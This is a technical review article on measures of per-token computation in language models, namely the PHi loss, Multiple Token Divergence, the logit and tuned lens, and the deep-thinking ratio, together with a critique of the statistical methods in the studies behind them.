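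This happens because the top layers receive only the codes, so they can predict the second copy only if the string's content passes through the PHi layer. A random string of 30 tokens from an alphabet of 18 takes 125 bits to write down, more than it takes to describe the five-state automaton with its ten edges. By the definition of sophistication, those 125 bits are data and not part of the program, but the PHi layer has no separate channel for data that the model needs later.

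The paper's plots of individual tokens show a cluster of copied tokens with a low next-token loss and a high PHi loss. These tokens must come from the string's second appearance, because the string is random and can't be predicted the first time. Their high PHi loss suggests that the bottom layers, which have access to all earlier tokens, look up the next token and put it into the code only when the string recurs. This keeps the PHi loss down overall, because many random strings never recur. If the model instead transmitted the string once and then reused the earlier codes, we would expect a low PHi loss on the second appearance.

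New automata show a similar pattern. In the appendix's examples, their higher PHi loss is most visible late in the sequences, whereas a program that the model builds once should cause most of its loss early. Perhaps the counts stay in the bottom layers, which pass on only the result of each lookup. The summed PHi loss would then grow with both the size of a rule and the number of times the model uses it.

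Increasing the share of copies in the sequence could decide between the two explanations. Herrmann and colleagues expect the PHi loss per token to fall, because the amount of new random material would limit the information that has to pass, but they don't report a test. If the bottom layers instead send the result of each lookup as new information, the loss should stay high even with ten copies of each string, unless the prior learns to do the copying itself.

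The seriousness of the failure depends partly on what counts as work. Finding the right place in the earlier text to copy from takes some computation, and the attention heads that Akyürek and colleagues found on new automata do much the same thing. The LSTM showed no such cluster of copied tokens, probably because LSTMs are bad at copying. Herrmann and colleagues regard the high score as a conceptual problem, since most definitions of interesting structure exclude repetition. Their later paper on Multiple Token Divergence includes copying among its test tasks.

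Real text contains a lot of copying. Stories repeat the names of their characters, and programs repeat the names of their variables and functions, which may be strings that weren't in the model's training data. A high PHi loss on stories and code could therefore come partly from repeated names.

### Inserting the layer into Llama

For real text, Herrmann and colleagues used Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. They froze its parameters and trained a PHi layer for 10,000 steps on web text and two collections of maths problems. They did this 14 times, each time placing the PHi layer after a different even-numbered layer, from 2 to 28.

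In the early placements, the PHi loss was very low and the next-token loss rose well above that of the original model, which suggests posterior collapse. Early placements may be more vulnerable because more of the frozen layers then receive noisy substitutes for the states they were trained on.

In later placements, the next-token loss stayed close to that of the original model, but a very late placement has a different drawback. After layer 28, only the output matrix remains, so the codes need to contain little more than the next-token prediction. The PHi loss there measures how hard it is to anticipate that prediction from earlier ones, which is quite different from the size of a program.

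Herrmann and colleagues chose the placements after layers 18, 20, 22 and 24 because they saw no sign of collapse there and the PHi loss differed most between the types of text.

### Choosing the layer by its result

Avoiding collapse is a sound reason for choosing a placement, because one can check for collapse without knowing which texts should score high. The other reason is more problematic, because the experiment was meant to test whether the PHi loss separates demanding texts from undemanding ones, and the researchers chose the placements where it did so best. The guide *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to analyze and then to test it.

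Of the five types of text, Herrmann and colleagues expected literature and code to score highest. A meaningless score would put those two on top one time in ten. With 14 unrelated placements, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly 77 percent.

Four neighbouring placements showed it, which is probably stronger evidence than one independent result but much weaker than four. Four such results would be very unlikely if the placements were unrelated, but they all use the same texts and the same frozen model. Neighbouring hidden states also have much in common, because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

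Similar choices have produced false findings elsewhere. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examined models of electrical brain recordings, where researchers often report that a middle layer is more informative than the last one. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. The middle layer's apparent advantage became a disadvantage in nine cases, but a real advantage remained in 11 others. Choosing and scoring a layer on the same data therefore doesn't always make a result false, but readers can't tell whether the reported advantage is real.

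The bias is small if neighbouring layers give nearly the same score. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used a two-stage search to choose a layer in each of several language models, then evaluated it on a separate test split. The top candidates' scores, which were partial correlations, differed by less than 0.015. Across 12 models, the test result differed from the earlier one by 4.3 percent on average and 14.1 percent at most, and it was lower in nine of them. The PHi loss is more prone to this bias because its results depend strongly on the placement.

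A held-out check for Llama would take little compute. One could choose the PHi layer's placement using half of the texts, then measure the PHi loss at that placement on different licences, different books and code from different programmers. Training several PHi layers there from different random initializations would show how much the ranking depends on chance. Alternatively, one could choose the placement by a rule that ignores the ranking, such as taking the earliest placement at which the next-token loss is within 2 percent of the original model's.

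Another useful control is a copy of the model with random parameters. In the brain-recording study, the largest advantage that survived also appeared in an untrained model, so training couldn't have caused it. If a PHi layer in an untrained Llama also gave literature and code the highest scores, the ranking would reflect some property of the texts rather than computation the model learned to do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that claims about the inside of AI systems need the same care as other statistical claims. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics seemed to show activity in a dead salmon.

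Herrmann and colleagues show the results for all 14 placements and say that they used heuristics to choose among them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) calls on researchers to disclose when a finding appears only under particular settings, and this reporting meets that demand. The choice of layers 18 to 24 is best treated as a hypothesis based on the five text types, which still needs to be tested on other data.

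### Five types of text

The texts behind the comparison were these:

| Type | Texts | Expected PHi loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial tasks | Five: a multiplication table, the dates of January 2025 with weekdays, 1 to 50 in binary, 1 to 50 in Spanish, one eight-letter string repeated 64 times | Low |
| Licences | Three: MIT, Apache 2.0, GNU General Public License 2.0 | Low |
| Random words | Web texts with their words shuffled | Low |
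| Literature | The openings of ten works from Project Gutenberg, a free online library | High |
| Code | Files from one private Python code base for processing music data | High |

At layers 18 to 24, literature and code had a higher PHi loss than the other three types. Next-token loss did not separate literature and code from the others at any placement.

These texts contain thousands of tokens but few independent examples. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the mistake of treating related measurements, such as many from the same animal, as independent. Tokens from the same licence are also related. More tokens from the GNU licence would help estimate the PHi loss on that licence more precisely, but would not measure it on other memorised texts. The effective sample size is three for licences and arguably one for code, since all the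 code files come from the same project.

The types also differ in ways other than the amount of new structure. The trivial tasks are mostly lists and tables, the licences are legal boilerplate, and the shuffled texts have no grammar, while literature and code are long, coherent texts that reuse the same names. A sharper comparison would hold the style constant, for instance by pairing a passage the model can recite with an unfamiliar one by the same author. This would resemble the comparison between memorised and new automata.

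Herrmann and colleagues assumed that the model had never seen the literary texts, because Project Gutenberg had added them only recently. But *Fix Bayonets!*, for example, is a book from the 1920s, and copies may have been online elsewhere. This is a minor worry, because memorisation should lower the PHi loss, and the literary texts still had a high loss.

### Automata and maths problems in Llama

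Herrmann and colleagues also gave Llama strings from PFAs, with an instruction explaining the task. There is reason to think a model trained on ordinary text can do this, though it isn't obvious. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* that such models can learn hidden Markov models, a closely related kind of generator, from examples in a prompt. Akyürek and colleagues note that their automata can be rewritten as hidden Markov models.

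With the PHi layer after layer 20 of Llama, PHi loss was higher for more complex automata in most bins of next-token loss. In the small transformer this was true in every bin, and the paper gives no correlation for Llama. But the data in this experiment was not used to choose layers 18 to 24, so the experiment partly makes up for the missing held-out check.

The hardest test uses the MATH dataset, which contains competition problems with worked solutions and difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Herrmann and colleagues measured the PHi loss while Llama processed the solutions. After controlling for next-token loss, the partial correlation between PHi loss and difficulty level was 0.079, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.09.

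That explains about 0.6 percent of the remaining variance, compared with 14 percent for the small transformer on automata. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, guessing that the solution with the higher PHi loss belongs to the harder problem would be right about 52.5 percent of the time, so PHi loss is nearly useless for judging a single problem. The paper calls the relationship highly significant, which means only that it is unlikely to be zero.

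The interval is also narrower than it should be. An interval this narrow would require about 38,000 independent problems, or at least 17,000 if rounding made it look narrower than it was, but MATH has only 12,500. The most likely explanation is that the analysis pooled measurements of the same problems from several placements, which would again count related measurements as independent. The true interval is probably wider, but with 5,000 or more problems it would still exclude zero.

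A weak correlation could arise even if the PHi loss is a good measure of computation. The difficulty levels describe how hard the problems are for people to solve, but Llama was reading finished solutions, whose steps may be easy to follow even if they were hard to find. Harder problems also have longer solutions, as Herrmann and colleagues note in their later paper, so they could require more computation in total without requiring more per token. Averaging over tokens removes this effect of length. Freezing the model adds another source of error, because its hidden states never adapted to the bottleneck.

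## Comparing the full model with a shallow predictor

Many of the PHi layer's problems come from its position inside the model, where it replaces hidden states with noisy substitutes. Multiple Token Divergence (MTD) leaves the hidden states alone and compares two predictions of the next token, one from the full model and one from a small module called the shallow predictor, which doesn't run the current position through the model's many layers. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the layers contributed little at that position that a much smaller network couldn't have. Herrmann and colleagues published the method in December 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

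### Multi-token prediction heads

Some recent language models come with a suitable shallow predictor. During training, their developers attach one or more small modules, called multi-token prediction heads, that learn to predict tokens beyond the next one. This can improve the model, and it also speeds up text generation through speculative decoding. A head proposes tokens using little computation, and the full model checks several of them in one pass, which takes less time than generating them one by one. This saves time only if the proposed tokens often match those the full model would generate, so a good head already imitates the full model. MTD uses only the head that predicts the token after the next one.

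Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the". After reading "on", the full model computes a final hidden state and uses it to predict "the". The head takes this hidden state and the token "the", and predicts the word that follows. The full model predicts that word too, but only after running "the" through all its layers.

In symbols, let h_t now stand for the hidden state after the last layer, and e_t for the vector of token x_t before the first layer. The head uses a matrix, b, to combine the previous hidden state with the latest token:

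c_t = b(h_{t−1}, e_t)

One transformer block, M, then processes the combined vectors:

d_t = M(c_1, …, c_t)

Finally, the full model's output matrix turns d_t into a probability for every token. The full model applies the same matrix to h_t, which the head does not receive as input.

The head receives the results of the full model's work at every earlier position, whereas a small language model would start from the raw text. MTD therefore covers only what the layers add at the current position. Suppose a model is given "17 × 24 =", computes 408 at the equals sign, and then outputs the three digits as separate tokens. The score may be high at the equals sign, but it could be low for the second and third digits because the head may be able to get them from the hidden state at the equals sign. The full model still runs all its layers for each of those digits.

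Writing π for the full model's distribution and π_s for the shallow predictor's, the definition is

MTD(t) = D( π(· | x_1, …, x_t) ‖ π_s(· | h_1, …, h_{t−1}, x_t) )

For a vocabulary of three tokens, let the full model's probabilities be 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the shallow predictor's 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Then

MTD = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.4) + 2 × 0.05 ln(0.05/0.3) = 0.730 − 0.179

or about 0.55 nats. If the tokens really occur with the full model's probabilities, the shallow predictor's next-token loss will be 0.55 nats higher on average. That makes the unit easier to interpret than that of the PHi loss, because no redundant latent codes can inflate it.

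### Why the predictor needs the latest token

The definition would also work if the shallow predictor received only h_{t−1} and the earlier states, without x_t, as the prior in the original PHi layer did. But the score would then include information supplied by the token itself.

The three-state automaton from the previous section shows how. Suppose a model has memorised it and the automaton is in state 1, where it produces *a* or *b* with equal probability. After *a*, the next token must be *c*. After *b*, it is *a* or *d* with equal probability. A predictor without the latest token can at best average the two cases, giving *c* a probability of ½ and *a* and *d* ¼ each. In either case, the divergence from the full model's prediction is 0.69 nats, even though the full model only had to apply a memorised rule to one token. A shallow predictor that receives the token can also apply the rule,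 which can reduce the divergence to zero.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) considers a predictor that works from a summary of a text, and splits its divergence from the best prediction based on the whole text into two parts. One part comes from information missing from the summary, and the other from the predictor's imperfect use of the summary. Improving the predictor can remove only the second part. The same split applies to MTD, with the full model's prediction as the target. A shallow predictor that receives each token as it comes has the whole text, so the first part is zero and any remaining divergence must come from the predictor's failure to reproduce what the full model computed.

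Herrmann and colleagues use a more extreme example, in which a model has learned both sequences of random tokens and sequences of a single repeated token. Telling the two types apart takes one bit, so the PHi loss should be low. But the output changes from equal probabilities for all tokens to nearly all the probability on one token. They give the possible divergence as log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

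The 17 bits are a worst case because they require a predictor that doesn't allow for the repeated token. If both types are equally common, a well-trained predictor that doesn't see the latest token would give the repeated token about half the probability and spread the rest over the vocabulary. The divergence would then be about one bit for either type. In general, the average divergence of an ideal predictor can't exceed the information it is missing. The example still shows that a score computed without the latest token can be high when the model does hardly any computation.

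Herrmann and colleagues also apply the correction to the PHi loss, by giving the prior the latest token along with the earlier codes. The prior can then predict anything that is easy to extract from the token, so the modified PHi loss should measure only the information that the bottom layers needed more computation to derive. The argument is the same as for MTD, but the experiments support it only for MTD.

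### The five tasks again

Herrmann and colleagues compared the four variants by training 12-layer transformers from scratch with either a PHi layer or a shallow predictor, each with and without the latest token. They trained every variant eight times. The tasks were the four from the first paper plus copying.

MTD with the latest token separated the tasks most clearly. It was high on new automata and consistently low on the other tasks, including copying, where the original PHi loss had been misleadingly high. The improvement may come from the shallow predictor's inputs. It has one attention step and access to the full model's earlier hidden states, which is probably enough to find the first copy of a string and read off the next token. Since the shallow predictor can then copy too, copying no longer counts as computation.

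Without the latest token, MTD was high on both new and memorised automata, as the three-state example suggests, because nearly every token in both tasks reveals a choice between edges. Giving the latest token to the PHi layer's prior did not noticeably improve the PHi loss.

The models also had to rank new automata by description length. Next-token loss alone had a correlation of 0.367 with description length. After controlling for that loss, MTD with the latest token had a partial correlation of 0.524 (95 percent confidence interval 0.480 to 0.565), the strongest of the four variants. This corresponds to 27 percent of the remaining variance, compared with 14 percent for the PHi loss in the first paper. Under that paper's bell-curve assumption, the automaton with the higher MTD would be the more complex one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the PHi loss.

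For MTD without the latest token, the partial correlation was negative, so a researcher using this variant would have ranked the automata in the wrong order. Perhaps the model is less confident about the rules of a large automaton, and each new token therefore changes its predictions less.

The token-by-token results support the general argument less well. Among tokens with similar next-token loss, more complex automata scored clearly higher on only two variants, MTD with the latest token and the PHi loss without it. If the latest token only removed irrelevant information, it should have helped both measures. The paper doesn't explain why the PHi loss did not benefit. Perhaps a prior working with noisy codes can't make good use of the token, but nobody has tested this.

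### Competition problems

Testing MTD on a large model takes little extra work if the model already has a prediction head. Herrmann and colleagues used a version of MiMo-7B, Xiaomi's seven-billion-parameter model, that was fine-tuned on example answers. They ran it on the worked solutions in the MATH test set and averaged the MTD over each solution.

MTD had a correlation of 0.179 with the problems' difficulty level (interval 0.152 to 0.203), while next-token loss had a correlation of −0.249. Individual tokens in solutions to harder problems were therefore slightly easier for the model to predict, even though its predictions differed more from the shallow predictor's. Controlling for next-token loss lowered MTD's correlation only slightly, to 0.162.

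This opposite pattern is some of the best evidence that MTD isn't just next-token loss. The two are positively correlated across the solutions that MiMo wrote itself (r = 0.255), so one might have expected them to move in the same direction as difficulty increases. But MTD's correlation with difficulty is small. At 0.179, it explains about 3 percent of the variance, and choosing the harder of two problems by MTD would be right about 56 percent of the time.

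MiMo also wrote ten solutions to each problem. Across these solutions, the partial correlation between MTD and difficulty was 0.199 (interval 0.189 to 0.208). MTD was higher throughout the solutions to harder problems, so the result doesn't depend on a few hard steps in the middle. The interval is probably too narrow because ten solutions to one problem are not independent, but zero is still well outside any plausible range.

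For a model without a prediction head, researchers have to train one. Herrmann and colleagues did this for Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, with heads of one, two and three transformer blocks. They froze the model, copied its last layers as a starting point for the head, and trained the head to minimise the divergence. The training data were 80 percent web text and 20 percent maths problems. Each head took between 9 and 11 hours on one consumer graphics card. The results for both models were as follows:

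| | MiMo | Mistral, one block | Mistral, two blocks | Mistral, three blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model's next-token loss | 1.345 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Shallow predictor's next-token loss | 1.425 | 1.298 | 1.217 | 1.178 |
| Mean MTD | 0.469 | 0.553 | 0.476 | 0.429 |
| Partial correlation with difficulty, supplied solutions | 0.162 | 0.109 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Partial correlation with difficulty, model's own solutions | 0.199 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.043 |

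The effect has the same direction in Mistral but is weaker, especially for solutions the model wrote itself. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from having the head during its original training. The model can then learn to keep information in its hidden states that helps the head later.

Mistral is also the fairer comparison with the PHi loss in Llama 3.2 3B, because in both cases the researchers froze the model and trained an added module. The PHi loss had a partial correlation of 0.079 with difficulty. Mistral's results on supplied solutions, 0.094 to 0.109, are barely higher, and the models differ in size and training. MiMo's much higher figure may be due as much to the model as to the measure. Computing the PHi loss and MTD on the same pretrained model would settle this.

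If the full model's probabilities were right for the text, the shallow predictor's next-token loss would exceed the full model's by exactly the MTD. In the table, MiMo's loss gap is 0.08 nats and its MTD is 0.469, so most of the divergence did not make the full model better at predicting the text. In Mistral, the loss gap is between 55 and 64 percent of the MTD.

Herrmann and colleagues take MiMo's small gap as a sign that its head predicts well. Another explanation is that fine-tuning made the full model too confident on text it did not write, which would increase the divergence without any useful computation. The correlation with difficulty also appeared in MiMo's own solutions, where a mismatch with someone else's writing can't be the cause. So overconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but some of the MTD may not represent an improvement in the prediction.

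### Too strong or too weak a predictor

MTD depends on how capable the shallow predictor is. If the predictor were as capable as the full model, it would reproduce every prediction and MTD would be zero on all texts. Herrmann and colleagues note that with a very weak predictor, MTD adds little information beyond next-token loss.

In the limiting case, the predictor always gives every token the same probability. MTD is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy of the full model's prediction. (Entropy is the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were right.) The score would measure only how confident the full model is. A licence recited from memory would score close to the maximum, which is 11.9 nats for MiMo's vocabulary, even though the model has almost nothing to infer from it.

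The three Mistral heads cover a small part of the range between these extremes. Going from one block to three lowered the mean MTD by 22 percent but changed the correlations with difficulty by less than their margin of error. This suggests that rankings of texts are more stable than the scores, and that a score of 0.5 nats is hard to interpret without a description of the predictor. But three blocks are less than a tenth of Mistral's 32 layers, and nobody has shown that the ranking would stay the same with a head of ten blocks.

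A small module may also fail for reasons unrelated to computation in the intended sense. A model asked for the capital of Burkina Faso can retrieve "Ouagadougou" from its parameters. A single block has far fewer parameters and may not have stored the name, so the score could be high even though the model inferred no new rule from the prompt. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that MTD may not distinguish real effort from simple patterns that exceed the small module's capacity.

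Work on pairs of complete models suggests this concern is realistic. *R2R* (2025) describes a system in which a small language model writes most of a text and a large one takes over at tokens where their reasoning would diverge. In 7.6 million tokens of training data, the small model's predictions had 3.8 times as much entropy at these divergent tokens as elsewhere. Rare tokens were also more likely to be divergent, probably because small models have too little capacity to learn them well. A shallow predictor, unlike the small model, receives the large model's hidden states, but it may also predict rare tokens poorly.

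The memorised tasks in the five-task comparison don't rule this out, because a small module can store ten automata or ten short strings. A better test would use text that MiMo can reproduce from memory but its head can't. The licences and trivial tasks from the PHi experiments would be a good start. The paper on MTD reports no such test.

What the score measures also depends on the choice of weaker predictor. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a base model with a stronger reasoning model that has the same vocabulary. Its disagreement score is the reasoning model's average loss on tokens drawn from the base model's distribution. This resembles MTD with the two predictors swapped, except that the score doesn't fall to zero when two uncertain models agree. Because both models run all their layers, their disagreement can show where further training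 changed the model's choices, but it doesn't directly measure how much computation one forward pass did.

### Information instead of work

Even with an ideal choice of predictor, MTD measures how far the full model's prediction moved from the shallow predictor's, which may have little to do with how many steps the move required. A simple example is parity, which is even if a string of bits contains an even number of ones and odd otherwise. Suppose a model reads a string of bits and has to complete the sentence "The number of ones is" with "even" or "odd".

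If the shallow predictor can't compute the parity, the best it can do is give each word a probability of ½. A full model that computes the parity gives the right word a probability close to 1. The divergence is then at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the parity is a single bit of information. This limit is the same for strings of 10 bits and 1,000 bits, although the longer string requires about a hundred times as many operations.

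The score may even be close to zero. If a model keeps a running parity of random bits in its hidden states as it reads them, the shallow predictor can take the finished result from an earlier hidden state when the model has to answer. The score is also low during reading, because each next bit is random regardless of the parity so far, so the parity doesn't affect the model's predictions. MTD would then miss the computation at every position. The same could happen whenever a model computes something long before the text calls for it.

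A simple fact that the small module hasn't stored may therefore score higher than a long calculation with a yes-or-no answer. MTD can still help compare texts, since a text that requires many derived predictions will usually have a higher average score than one that requires none. But the model may have done a lot of computation at a position with a low score, and scores aren't necessarily proportional to the amount of computation.

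### Using the divergence during generation

Herrmann and colleagues also use the two distributions to steer what a model writes, a method they call Divergence Steering. A parameter α moves the probabilities along a curve through both distributions. At α = 0 the model writes as usual, and at α = 1 it uses the shallow predictor's probabilities. Negative values move away from the shallow predictor. In the three-token example above, α = −0.1 raises the first token's probability from 0.90 to 0.93. On four artificial tasks that reward valid and original output, positive values helped the model find hidden relationships, mostly by reducing memorised answers, while negative values helped it construct patterns. In a creative writing test with MiMo, where another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the stories, α = −0.1 did best on 10 of 21 criteria, including overall impression, and ordinary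 generation did best on 6. Stronger steering away from the shallow predictor tended to make the prose more overwrought. Preliminary experiments on reasoning found no clear improvement.

Their other proposals include using MTD to select training data and to give difficult steps more computation. In a follow-up, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026), group members Herrmann and Schmidhuber class the PHi loss and MTD as measures of information gain, which show what a system has learned only after it has done the computation. This limits such uses, because a system choosing among many possible texts needs an estimate beforehand. They therefore study whether past progress in compressing data predicts further progress, and prove that the expected gain falls exponentially with the time since the last improvement.

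Computing MTD at a given position requires the full model's prediction there, so the score is available only after the forward pass. This isn't a problem for measuring the pass, but it limits how the score can be used to save computation. A low score can at most help decide how much computation to use on the tokens that follow.

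## Reading the prediction layer by layer

MTD gives a single number for all of a model's layers together, so it can't show where in the model the prediction formed. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, researchers can turn the hidden state after each layer into a provisional prediction and see at which layer it comes close to the final one. Some researchers treat a late change in the prediction as a sign that the model did a lot of computation on the token, while others have found that the late layers mostly adjust a prediction the model has already reached.

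### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To predict the next token, a model rescales its last hidden state to a standard size and multiplies it by the output matrix. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed doing the same with the hidden states of earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. If h_l is the hidden state after layer l and W is the output matrix, the provisional prediction is

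p_l = softmax(W · Norm(h_l))

Norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the logits (the scores for all tokens) into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that an early hidden state already has the format the output matrix requires. Only the last hidden state has to have that format, so an earlier one may contain the right information in a form the matrix can't decode.

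*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw logit lens readings can be misleading. In the early layers of open models such as Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top prediction was mostly a token outside the 1,000 most common. Nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside those 1,000, so arbitrary picks would give roughly the same result.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

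p_l = softmax(W · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training adjusts the matrix A_l and the vector b_l to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the corrected reading, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Llama 3 8B's vectors are 4,096 numbers long, so each A_l has about 17 million parameters.

With this correction, more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80 percent of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first predicts frequent words and then refines the prediction.

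However, the guesses might come from the lens. Even if an early hidden state contained nothing useful, training would teach the lens to predict frequent tokens, since those are the best guesses without information. To test this, the researchers trained another lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers, which suggests that the hidden states themselves favour it.

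The tuned lens tests whether a linear map can extract the final prediction from a layer's hidden state, though that map may reproduce some of what the later layers would have done. The logit lens tests whether applying the output matrix directly to the hidden state already gives the prediction. A late change in the logit lens can therefore mean either that the model computed the prediction late, or that it computed it early and converted it to the output format late.

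### Settling depth and the deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the logit lens to measure how hard a model works on each token. They compare the provisional prediction p_l with the final prediction p_L by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

D_l = H((p_L + p_l)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(p_l)

H is entropy, and the first term is the entropy of the average of the two distributions. The divergence is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum, 1 bit, if they have no token in common. The settling depth is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is at most a threshold g:

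c = first l with min(D_1, …, D_l) ≤ g

A token counts as a deep-thinking token if c is at least ρL, rounded up to a whole layer, where L is the number of layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a generated text. Chen and colleagues use g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, so the band covers roughly the last 15 percent of layers. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 36 layers, the band starts at layer 31.

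In this example, the model has ten layers, and the band consists of layers 9 and 10. The table shows two tokens that the model ends up predicting with certainty, with each token's provisional probability and the divergence in bits at every layer.

| Layer | Token A: probability | Token A: D | Token B: probability | Token B: D | Token B: smallest D so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
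| 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Token A settles at layer 9 and is a deep-thinking token. Token B settles at layer 4, although its probability then falls back to 10 percent and the divergence rises above the threshold again until layer 9.

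Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum to make settling strict, but it doesn't change the layer at which a token settles, because the smallest divergence so far first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the divergence itself. A token whose divergence reaches the threshold early and then rises above it again still counts as settled. A strict version would use the largest divergence from layer l onwards, which would put token B at layer 9. The paper doesn't report how often divergence rises again like this. Gupta and colleagues measured both the first and the last time a token reached a given rank under the tuned lens and found similar patterns, so the average may not change much.

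The threshold also depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper doesn't state. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.693. Chen and colleagues also tried g = 0.75 and still found ratios that varied between texts. In nats, every token would have settled at the first layer, and the ratio would always have been zero. The natural reading is therefore base 2. (Some software, including a widely used SciPy function, returns the square root of the divergence. Its maximum in nats is 0.83, so this argument alone doesn't exclude that version, but the paper's formula has no root.)

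The base of the logarithm affects how strict the threshold is. If the final prediction is certain of one token, a provisional prediction meets a threshold of 0.5 bits once it gives that token about 29 percent probability. With a threshold of 0.5 nats, 12 percent is enough. The rule is loose in both cases, since a later rise from 29 to 99 percent doesn't count as late settling.

By the paper's definition, lowering ρ adds layers to the band, so the ratio can only rise or stay the same. The paper mistakenly states that a lower ρ narrows the band and reduces the ratio. The formula for the lens also leaves out the rescaling step, probably as shorthand, because the paper leaves it out for the final layer too.

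### Which tokens settle late

In one answer from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled in fairly shallow layers. Tokens after "+" or "=" and the symbols of the answer settled in much deeper layers. The answer "13" tended to settle in shallower layers once it had appeared in the text, probably because the model could then copy it. In two sample answers to another problem, 13.9 and 19.0 percent of the tokens were deep-thinking tokens.

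The tuned lens shows a similar pattern in ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. Determiners such as "the" reached the top rank around layer 5 of 32 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", the first token reached the top rank in Pythia around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

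These results fit the idea that harder predictions take more layers, but word frequency could explain part of them. If the lens's top prediction in the early layers is "the" for most texts, it will be right early whenever the answer is "the". The order within a fact is better evidence, because "City" is easy to predict after "New York" but is not a default guess.

Chen and colleagues assume that late settling reflects effort. Their main support is a correlation between the ratio and correct answers, which a later section examines. They warn against comparing the ratio across models or modes. The ratio fell when they set GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning level, which changes only the prompt. They suggest that the model then does less work per token but generates more tokens. Length alone doesn't lower the ratio, so the additional tokens must have settled earlier on average.

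### What the later layers add

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied the layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 more directly. Most of their results come from running Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on 10 random examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They repeated the main experiments on smaller and larger models.

The researchers' simplest measure divides the length of the vector that a layer adds by the length of the hidden state it adds to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this relative contribution was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Many layers in the first half added vectors that pointed against the hidden state, which the researchers interpret as erasing information. Layers in the second half mostly added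 vectors that pointed the same way as the hidden state, which strengthens what is already there.

The architecture explains part of the decline. Hidden states grow in magnitude as layers add to them, while each layer receives a rescaled input and initially produces outputs of about the same size. A late layer's output therefore tends to change the hidden state's direction less. Larger parameters could compensate, but most training procedures penalise them. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) mentions a proposed remedy that scales down the output of each rescaling step to limit this growth. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that useful computation is similarly concentrated in some layers of protein models.

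A layer that adds little to the hidden state can still be important, so Csordás and colleagues also ran the same text twice, once normally and once with one layer skipped. They measured how much the later layers' additions and the output probabilities changed, and took the largest change over all positions and examples in case some layers are needed only rarely.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what later layers added, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So the late layers seem to make useful contributions that depend little on one another.

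In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. The logit lens's provisional predictions began to approach the final one at about the same point in the model. They conclude that the second half refines the current prediction instead of computing intermediate results that later tokens can use.

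The second experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it might appear, because the text was the same in both runs and skipping a layer couldn't change which token came next. Suppose the late layers compute that 17 × 24 is 408. During normal generation, later positions get that result from the written token "408". In the experiment, that token is already in the text, so it stays there even when the late layers are skipped. The experiment shows that later positions rarely take information directly from the late hidden states.

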